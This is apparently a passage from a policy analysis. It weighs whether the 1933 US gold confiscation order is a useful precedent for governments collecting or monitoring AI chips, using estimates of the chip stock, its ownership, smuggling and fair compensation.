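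The figure of 20 million is also a year old. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A government with a perfect inventory from twelve months earlier would then miss more than half of the world's AI computing power.

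### What the chips are worth

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia earned about $264 billion from data-centre computing products between early 2022 and October 2025, according to accounts collected by Epoch AI.

A smuggling case described below gives another way to estimate the total. It involved servers worth $2.5 billion with a computing power of about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 20 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $350 billion. The true figure could be well below that, because Google pays less for chips it designs itself, and older chips have lost value since their owners bought them. But neither estimate includes the buildings, power supply and cooling, without which the chips are of little use.

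### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, most of it in its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The last column of the table applies these shares to the 20 million total.

| Owner | Share of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
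|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | 5.0 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 46% | 9.2 |
| Everyone else | About 29% | 5.8 |

The companies best known for building AI models own little of this stock. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which owns most of what it uses, together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a government ordered owners to hand over their chips, Anthropic could lose most of its computing power even if the order went only to its cloud providers.

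Ownership can also be divided. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that developers or outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and that a company may have pledged its chips as security for a loan. If the government took those chips, the lender would want to know what happened to its security.

"Everyone else" includes CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese technology companies, which are large and fairly easy to find. It also includes universities, small firms and individuals. Epoch assigns a significant minority of the world total to "Other" owners without a full breakdown, so nobody outside the industry can say how much the smallest owners hold.

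Owners of small clusters could take up most of a collector's time even if they held very little of the stock. If they held 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, in clusters averaging 100 each, there would be 2,000 clusters, each in a server room or rented cabinet. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI computing power.

### Where they are

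Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch calculates these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The US government could therefore apply its own law to nearly three quarters of the stock. American companies also own data centres abroad, where local courts might intervene.

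China's share could rise, but its own factories are far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The largest sites are impossible to hide. Epoch AI finds them in satellite images and building permits, and estimates that 99 of them have a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11. A small cluster is easier to hide because it needs far less power. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, or perhaps 22 with cooling and other equipment, which is no more than a few home chargers for electric cars.

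### Gaming cards

Epoch's totals cover chips built for AI and exclude gaming graphics cards, though these can run small AI models well. By Nvidia's specifications, its RTX 4090 gaming card, released in 2022, performs about a third as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 48 of them would match 16 H100s on paper.

In practice, gaming cards would not match data-centre chips. The gaming card has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the standard H100, and lacks the fast direct links that let thousands of data-centre chips work on one model, so training a leading model on gaming cards would be slow and wasteful. Collecting them would mean taking cards from millions of homes for little gain, so most of the practical questions concern data-centre chips. Without an explicit exemption for gaming cards, a rule that counted only peak speed could apply to someone with a room full of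 them.

### Who keeps records

Chipmakers know what they sold and to whom, but the first buyer is often not the user. An exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. A maker's sales records are therefore very good for counting chips but less reliable for locating them.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Comparing the two records leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, includes them among its suspected cases but allows that none may have gone there.

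The big cloud companies almost certainly have the best records of their own chips, since they have to repair and insure them and list them in their accounts. A government could probably find out where most of the American stock is with a few requests. Small owners keep records too, but the government would first have to identify them.

Export licences cover only chips that leave the country, so they omit the 72% in the United States. They also record permission for shipments that may never happen. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that a House committee released in November 2026, covering Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped", so an inspector who used them as a list of chips in China could be wrong by several hundred thousand.

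President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data centre, or about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed Epoch uses. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalised its proposed rules for regular reporting. Even if the requirement had survived, it would have identified only the largest owners, who are the easiest to find.

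### Checking where a chip is

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smuggling has led members of Congress to propose tracking chips after they are sold. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where AI chips are. It was still a proposal at the end of October 2026, when Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise for *Should We Track AI Chips?* Feldgoise had studied the options with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

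Feldgoise and his colleagues wanted a method of locating chips that was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and they thought only two qualified. An inspector can go and look at the chip, or trusted servers can send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a hundredth of a second, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Delaying the reply, the most obvious way to cheat, only makes the chip look farther away.

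The group then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still said that the signals had serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement. A chip cannot reply, for example, if it is unplugged or cut off from the network. The authorities would then know that they should investigate, but not where to go.

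Distance limits are also less useful near a border. A limit of 1,500 kilometres would easily distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Beijing, but it would be much less useful for a chip that was supposed to be in Hanoi, because much of southern China is within that distance. Adding servers near the expected location would narrow the area.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's.

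Epoch reaches its estimate in two ways. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers. The cases range from a student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro accused of diverting about $2.5 billion in servers. Together they total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowers that total to account for claims that may be false and chips that may not have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that the authorities and the press detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling.

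The other method starts with sellers inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. Reporters found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual chip sales, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000, compared with about 530,000 from the first method.

The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both depend heavily on what journalists found, and either could be badly wrong about what journalists missed. Epoch averaged simulated results from the two methods, which it acknowledges raised the central estimate and narrowed the range.

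The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, and the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier made lower estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate built on the CNAS work.

| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

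Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers moved. The totals are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch assumes that more of the 2025 chips were powerful Blackwells.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traces chips through Southeast Asia and identifies purchases by Chinese universities as another route.

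On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he had come to believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reported his statement that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Huang had a commercial reason to play the problem down, so his admission is good evidence that smuggling exists, but it adds little about how much there is.

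Smuggling also shows the limits of in-person checks. One broker described a $120 million order so large that Nvidia insisted on sending staff to see the equipment installed. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among its smuggling cases.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement that MIRI's researchers would like governments to sign. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications that are safe. Much of the draft concerns verification, including tracking AI chips and what they are used for, because the two countries would not trust each other to comply.

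The draft applies only to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have to be in declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them. A person with one or two chips could keep them at home.

Sixteen H100-equivalents is a low threshold. At the price in the Supermicro case, they cost about $280,000, which a university department or small company could afford. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit, and one server with eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, would exceed it. As chips improve, a fixed threshold will cover smaller purchases and more owners. Raising it would exempt those owners but would also let people hide larger clusters.

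An owner could also try to stay below the limit by splitting a cluster. Someone with 160 H100s could put 16 in each of ten buildings and connect them over the internet. The slow links would make training harder but not impossible. Inspectors could catch this only if they knew how many chips the owner had bought, so the rule for small clusters depends on good sales records.

Chips could be consolidated without the government buying them. Amazon, for example, could keep its chips in the same building, declare the site and let inspectors in. Because a few companies own most of the stock and keep much of it in very large data centres, most of the world's AI computing power might never have to move. Mainly small owners would have to move their chips, and a government might find it simpler to buy them out. At $17,700 per chip, buying a hypothetical 1% of the stock would cost about $3.5 billion,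 compared with $350 billion for all of it.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective, since a better training method might produce a dangerous result with fewer chips.

### The bill in Congress

The closest thing in American politics to a proposal to collect chips is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Those provisions restrict what people may build rather than ordering them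 to hand over or relocate existing chips, although a pause would leave the owners of the largest clusters with much less use for their chips.

### The case against moving chips

The most practical objection to consolidation is that data centres already full of working chips have little space, electricity or cooling to spare for another owner's. Even the fastest companies take more than a few months to build a large site, though some have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Unless governments limited the move to small clusters or found spare capacity first, many chips would sit in storage for a long time.

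Moving small clusters would also interrupt ordinary work. A hospital that analyses scans on its own servers may keep them on site because patients' records are not allowed to leave the building. Researchers with a small cluster would have to compete for time in somebody else's facility. Most of these users are doing nothing that an agreement on superintelligence is meant to prevent, so the drafters need to show that collecting their chips would improve security enough to justify the disruption.

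A government that held all the chips in a few places could cut off a rival company or a critic. An enemy would also know exactly what to attack. The largest data centres are already visible from space, but consolidation would increase the danger by removing smaller sites that might survive an attack.

The argument for consolidation is that inspectors can properly monitor fifty buildings but not fifty thousand. If an agreement depends on the United States and China each being sure that the other is not secretly training a forbidden model, even a few unknown clusters may undermine it.

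### Monitoring chips where they are

The main alternative to collecting the chips is to check them where they are. Timed signals could confirm that a registered chip was still at its declared address, and inspectors would visit if the replies stopped or came from too far away. Owners would keep their buildings and carry on working. The chips would need software or hardware to answer the signals securely, which is easier to require in new chips than to add to millions of old ones.

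A timed signal can help to show whether a chip is in a country forbidden by export controls. That would not be enough to verify an agreement on AI training, because a chip at the right address could be training a banned model. Inspectors would also need some record of how owners used their chips, which companies would be reluctant to provide because it could reveal trade secrets.

For the largest data centres, collecting chips and monitoring them in place are nearly the same, since inspectors would visit the same buildings and ask for the same records. For the thousands of small clusters, monitoring in place spares owners from moving their chips but gives inspectors far more places to check. Neither approach helps with unreported clusters. A country could combine the two by monitoring large sites in place and offering to buy small clusters from owners who would rather sell than be inspected.

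## Which features of the gold order carry over to AI chips

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the April order and a government effort to collect AI chips. Writers mention the order most often when discussing Bitcoin. For example, Jackson Mikalic of the Bitcoin company Onramp treats it as a precedent for governments confiscating assets that people hold as savings.

People who want to control AI chips cite other precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares chip rules with American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and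 pharmacies to register and accept inspections. These precedents mostly bind governments, manufacturers and dealers. The gold order is closer to collecting privately owned chips in one respect, because it made private owners give up things they had bought legally.

| Feature | Gold in 1933 | AI chips | Effect on collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of holders | Banks named people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February | Makers, resellers and cloud companies keep sales records | Helps |
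| Reporting | Sworn reports came four months after the order to deliver | Owners could register before anything moves | Helps |
| Collection points | Member banks | Large data centres | Helps if they have room |
| Small holders | $100 each | 16 H100-equivalents | Helps |
| Professional users | Reasonable stocks for a trade | Hospitals, universities, firms | Hinders |
| Transport | The Treasury paid | A government could pay for moving and lost work | Helps, at a higher cost |
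| Legal authority | The President signed, but the law named the Treasury Secretary | Congress has passed no law for the purpose | Hinders until it does |
| What owners get back | Money that did most of what gold did | Money, but no way to do the same work | Hinders |
| Ageing | Gold kept its value | Newer chips make old ones less useful | Helps slowly |
| Hiding | A buried coin needed nothing | Chips in use need power, cooling and upkeep | Helps with large clusters |
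| Concentration | Households, firms and banks all held gold | Five companies own 71% of the computing power | Helps |
| Borders | One country could act alone | Several countries have to act together | Hinders |
| Courts | Judges relied on Congress's power over money | That power does not cover chips | Hinders |

### Methods a government could copy

The March 1933 lists of gold withdrawals went back only five weeks, so they missed people who had owned gold for years. Chip records should be much more complete, because chipmakers have sold most of today's computing power in the past two years and know who first bought it. Resellers make later owners harder to trace.

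If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a version of the draft agreement with notes on how to enforce it. It suggests that governments combine sales records with compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians who know how to build data centres. There were no equivalent technicians to interview in 1933, because people could store gold coins at home without expert help.

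Some of this record-keeping has already begun. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and to show that those customers verify the identities of their own customers. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, but a government could extend the same checks to domestic sales.

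The government ordered people to deliver their gold in April 1933 but didn't require sworn reports of holdings until August, when anyone who had defied the first order could report honestly only by admitting an offence. A chip programme could avoid this problem by opening a register before it orders owners to hand over their chips. Both owners and the data centres that house their chips could file reports, as the August order required of Frederick Campbell and the bank that held his gold.

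Deadlines could also come in stages. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of ten days to declare and centralise sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another thirty days for sites with more than 10,000. The April order gave everyone 26 days. Most of the coin surrendered after March 1933 came in around a new order or deadline, which is some reason to expect several deadlines to work better than one. The drawback, acknowledged on the website, is that a staged programme gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret sites.

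Member banks made good collection points because people already took money to them and coins took up little room. Large data centres are the obvious equivalent for chips. A small owner could send its machines to one and keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The MIRI proposal lets owners retain ownership. In that respect it is gentler than the April order, since nobody in 1933 could keep using gold after handing it to a bank.

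A chip programme could easily copy the gold order's payment for transport, but transport would be a small part of the owner's cost. If 1,000 chips earn $2 an hour each and work 70% of the time, a month out of service costs their owner about $1 million in lost rent. A programme that paid for removal but not for the lost rent would treat owners much worse than the Treasury treated people delivering coins.

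### Exemptions and the law

An exemption for small holdings would work better for chips than it did for gold. In 1933 the $100 allowance covered about five $20 coins, so the order still reached ordinary families with modest savings. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, the limit in their draft, at about $500,000 in 2025. Hardly any household has that much computing power. The previous section's lower figure of $280,000 was based on newer servers, which generally do more work per dollar.

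The order's exemption for professional users would not carry over well to AI chips. A dentist who kept gold turned it into fillings, after which it no longer threatened the Treasury's reserves. But a hospital can use a cluster to read scans and then use the same chips to train a prohibited model. The permitted use doesn't wear the chips out, and inspecting them doesn't reveal what they were used for the day before. An exemption for legitimate work would therefore need continuous monitoring, whereas in 1933 an official only had to judge whether the dentist's stock was reasonable.

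The April order came from the wrong official, a mistake Congress could easily avoid with AI chips. It has not yet given any official the power to collect them, so before the first notice goes out it could name the official, state what that official may demand and settle how owners get paid. A president who acted first and looked for authority afterwards would invite the same kind of legal challenge. Campbell represented himself, but the challengers this time would probably be companies with far better lawyers.

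### Most chips would be easier to find

Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so ownership is concentrated much as gold was in the Reserve Banks. In January 1934 Congress took the Reserve Banks' gold with a single Act, without sending agents door to door. Officials would likewise deal with most chips through a few meetings with large companies.

Meetings with chip owners would be harder than the 1934 meetings with the Reserve Banks. The Reserve Banks existed to serve the currency system, and their Board mainly wanted Congress to make the decision. Amazon and Google have shareholders and expect to earn money from their chips for years. Data & Society (2026) reports that data-centre loans use the chips as collateral, so lenders would also take part, whereas households rarely needed a creditor's permission to hand in their gold coins.

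Chips in use also need electricity and cooling. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The power figures below are based on 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment.

| H100s in one place | Approximate power | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Intelligence agencies could probably find them |
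| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Under 140 kilowatts | Possibly quite difficult |

A buried gold coin could go undetected for forty years, and from the Treasury's point of view it did harm just by staying buried. A chip in a crate is just as hard to find, but it can't be used to train AI until somebody installs it. A government could therefore tolerate some chips in storage if it were confident of noticing them once they were in use. The table suggests that it could be confident of noticing 10,000 chips but not 100.

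### Do old chips stop mattering?

Someone who hid gold in 1933 could wait for the law to change and sell it at a much higher price. Newer models will overtake hidden chips, so the passage of time should help the authority collecting them, although the evidence from 2026 suggests that this advantage grows more slowly than one might think.

AI chips last for years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives a physical life of seven to nine years and notes that Google Cloud kept one Nvidia model in service for nine. Staff at a research computing centre with 608 H100s replaced chips at an annualised rate of 0.82%. This is only a rough guide, since it comes from 146 days of data and about two replacements. But even at several times that rate, most of a hidden cluster would still work after five years.

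Old chips also stay useful. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers in early 2026 were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years before.

A deeper problem with relying on hidden chips to become obsolete is that an agreement that slowed the production of new chips would also slow this process, since chips become obsolete when better ones are made. Better training methods could still increase what the hidden chips can do.

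Collection might not have to last long, though. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that chips with secure built-in controls could eventually stay where they are, and estimates that developing such controls would take another two to five years, plus time to make new chips or refit old ones. If that is right, a government would need to keep track of chips for perhaps a decade, compared with the 41 years that the gold ban lasted.

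### What owners would lose

A man who took a $20 coin to a bank in April 1933 received $20 in notes, which bought the same groceries. He lost what turned out to be valuable protection against devaluation, but his daily life did not change. A company that sells 1,000 chips to the government is paid for them but can no longer do its work. It also cannot easily buy replacements if the same programme is collecting everyone else's chips.

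Owners would avoid most of this loss if they could keep their chips in a monitored building and use them remotely. For owners, this arrangement is therefore closer to the 1933 exchange than a compulsory purchase would be. It only works for permitted uses, so a company whose whole business was training larger models would lose that business wherever its chips were.

The effect on the government's finances would also be very different. In 1933 the government paid for gold with paper money, then raised the gold price and recorded a $2.8 billion profit. If it bought chips to leave them idle, they would lose value every month, and Congress would have to fund the purchase.

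The United States needed no help from foreign governments to carry out the April order, because a gold coin in Zurich did not reduce American reserves. But a cluster in another country could defeat an agreement on AI training even if every American owner obeyed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the share had been falling. That is still about a million H100-equivalents. The imbalance makes a bargain awkward, because American companies would put far more computing power under inspection than Chinese ones, and Chinese officials might see the inspections as a way to preserve an American lead.

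American courts would also be less helpful to the government. The judges who rejected gold owners' claims relied on Congress's power over money and on the face value of coins. Congress could probably order owners to deliver chips under other powers, such as its power over commerce. But chips have no face value, so Congress would have much more trouble setting a price that courts would accept.

### What would a fair price be?

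In 1933 one price covered every ounce. Chips come in many models and ages, and their value depends on what they can earn.

Suppose the government collects 1,000 chips that a company bought two years earlier for $30,000 each, close to the cost of the H100s in the MIRI estimate. If the company's accountants spread the $30 million cost evenly over five years, the chips now have a book value of $18 million. But if the company could rent out each chip at $2 an hour for 70% of the time, the chips would bring in about $36.8 million over the remaining three years, before costs, so the company would prefer compensation based on rental income.

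Neither is a good measure of market value. Book value depends on the useful life a company chooses for its accounts. Zeoli reports that companies use six years and that sceptics argue for three. The same chips would have a book value of $20 million on a six-year schedule and $10 million on a three-year one, although their market value would be the same.

The $36.8 million is too high because it leaves out electricity, staff, repairs and the building, and because a buyer pays today for rent that arrives later. Suppose those costs come to $4.9 million a year, an invented figure equal to 40% of the income, and a buyer wants a 10% annual return. If the chips had no value after three years, the buyer would pay about $18.3 million for the income, almost exactly the five-year book value.

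The match is a coincidence that disappears when rents change. According to SemiAnalysis, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October. These figures measure different kinds of rental, so they are not a single series, but they give a fair idea of the range.

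| Rent per chip per hour | Income over three years | What a buyer might pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $31.3 million | $13.7 million |
| $2.00 | $36.8 million | $18.3 million |
| $2.35 | $43.2 million | $23.7 million |
| $2.74 | $50.4 million | $29.6 million |

On these assumptions, a price of $18 million would have been well above market value in October 2025 and well below it a year later. Owners who sold at the start would have complained, much like people who surrendered gold at $20.67, that the price rose after they sold, although the market rather than the government would have raised it.

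Rents could also fall. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the prices AI companies charge their customers dropped in 2026 while chip rents rose, and that gap cannot widen for ever. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet capacity they had rented (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

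A fixed price should therefore follow what buyers pay for used chips of the same model and age shortly before the programme becomes public. Some evidence of these prices may now be available from Compute Exchange, which opened a market for used H100s and A100s in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). Rents could serve as a check, but they vary with the measure used. The median advertised rent in the week of the $2.74 figure was $3.53. Futures contracts might eventually provide a public benchmark. The exchange CME planned to start trading them in October 2026 (Dina, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, 2026), but the regulator has extended its review to January 2027.

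A single price for all chips would be a mistake. If the government offered $18,000 for any AI chip, owners would hand in old A100s and keep their newest and most powerful chips. Gold did not have this problem because one ounce of pure gold was as good as another.

Owners would also have a reason to delay. On the five-year schedule, the book value of the 1,000 chips falls by $500,000 a month. At $2 an hour each, the chips earn about $600,000 a month after running costs. Even if the price paid for the chips fell with their book value, owners would gain about $100,000 for each month they waited, unless a deadline or penalty removed that gain.

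### How a ban on use changes the price

Suppose the government bans all use of unregistered chips and offers to buy them a week later. The owner can no longer earn anything from the chips and might get only their scrap value, or their export value if export is still legal. A government following the reasoning in *Nortz* could argue that it owed almost nothing because the ban, rather than the purchase, had caused the loss.

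Unlike coins, chips have no face value, so a ban on using them could push their price close to zero. When they set compensation, American courts generally ignore changes in value that the taking itself causes, and they would probably treat a ban followed immediately by a cheap purchase as one scheme. The government would have a stronger case if it banned a dangerous use for everyone, whether or not it meant to collect the chips.

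A narrower ban, like the draft agreement's limits on training, would reduce the price much less. An H100 used to answer customers' questions would lose little value, and one in a cluster built for training might still be used for other work.

There is a practical case for paying owners the pre-ban price, even if the law allows less. If small clusters held 1% of the stock, paying their owners 50% more than the chips were worth would cost about $1.8 billion extra, which is not much for a programme that depends on small owners coming forward. In 1934 the Treasury saved money by refusing to pay the new gold price to people who had kept their gold, but it got very little of that gold.

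### How many missing chips would be too many?

By the end of January 1934, people still had not returned $471 million in gold coin and certificates, about a third of the amount outstanding at the height of the run. The government nonetheless achieved its three aims, which were larger reserves, an end to withdrawals and the freedom to raise the gold price. Each missing $20 coin did no harm beyond leaving the reserves $20 smaller.

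Missing chips could do much more damage than missing gold. The table uses Epoch AI's total of 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and the projected 50 million for the end of 2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a faster growth rate since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, which would bring the total for the end of 2026 to 66 million.

| Share missing | Of 20 million | Of 50 million | What the first figure compares with |
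|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 500,000 | Enough for several training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once |
| 10% | 2 million | 5 million | More than OpenAI used for everything at the end of 2025 |
| 25% | 5 million | 12.5 million | More than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had between them |

The comparisons come from Epoch AI, which estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once and that OpenAI had 1.7 million. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and leading models now take much more computing power to train, though companies do not publish how much. OpenAI needed its 1.7 million for research and for serving about a billion users as well as for training, so 2 million H100-equivalents must exceed what the company used to train any single model that year.

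Under the limits in the MIRI proposal, even 1% of chips left uncollected looks like far too many. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the amount of training it would prohibit. At the same efficiency, 200,000 H100s would get there in under an hour and a half.

But those 200,000 chips would have to work together. A single site housing them would need about 280 megawatts, which no government could miss. They could instead be split into 12,500 separate clusters of 16, each at the limit the draft already allows, but Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful training run across scattered sites at about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

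The dangerous cases lie between these extremes. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which governments may or may not be able to find, could reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days on the same assumptions. A cluster of 10,000 would need little more than a day, but intelligence agencies would probably know about it. An agreement with that limit could fail because of one missing cluster of 1,000 chips, or 0.005% of the 2025 stock, even though it could survive 1% of the stock going missing in tiny clusters.

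The share of chips surrendered would be a poor measure of success. Inspectors would do better to ask how large a cluster could escape their notice and how long that cluster would take to train something prohibited. They would also struggle to confirm a surrender rate of 99%, because estimates of the stock are so rough that the missing 1% might never have existed, like some of the $287 million in gold coin that the Federal Reserve Board wrote off.

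### Is 1933 an encouraging precedent?

The strongest reason for encouragement is that the gold order got results under poor conditions. The government wrote its rules in days during a banking collapse, got the legal authority wrong and had only patchy lists of owners. Gold was easy to hide, and its owners had good financial reasons to keep it. People still returned $914 million in coin and certificates within eleven months. Courts rejected nearly all the claims for more money, and the government corrected its legal mistake without having to abandon the programme.

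A chip programme would begin with better records and far fewer important owners than the gold order did, and chips use a lot of electricity. Most owners could keep their chips. Officials in 1933 collected a great deal of gold under worse conditions, so it is hard to argue that a modern government could not collect chips.

One argument against the precedent is that most of the gold that was returned came back before the April order, once the panic had eased. Chip owners bought their chips to use, not out of panic, and still want them. They are more like the people who had kept gold coin for years, who probably held on to more than half of what they had at the end of March.

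The US government also never had to prove to France, Britain or any other rival that Americans had handed in their gold. Under an agreement on superintelligence, the United States and China would each need to believe that the other had no significant secret cluster, and neither would accept an assurance that most people had probably complied. Failure would also be more serious. A family that kept its coins made the Treasury slightly poorer, whereas MIRI's researchers think that one successful secret project could be catastrophic for everyone.

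The objection is stronger for small clusters than for large ones. The 1933 precedent is encouraging but hardly necessary for the biggest data centres, since inspectors already know where they are. It is most relevant to owners who are hard to find and reluctant to cooperate, and the gold order's record with such owners is poor. The order is still an encouraging precedent if an agreement can tolerate a few hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, but if even one is too many, inspectors will need a way of finding it that Roosevelt's government never had.
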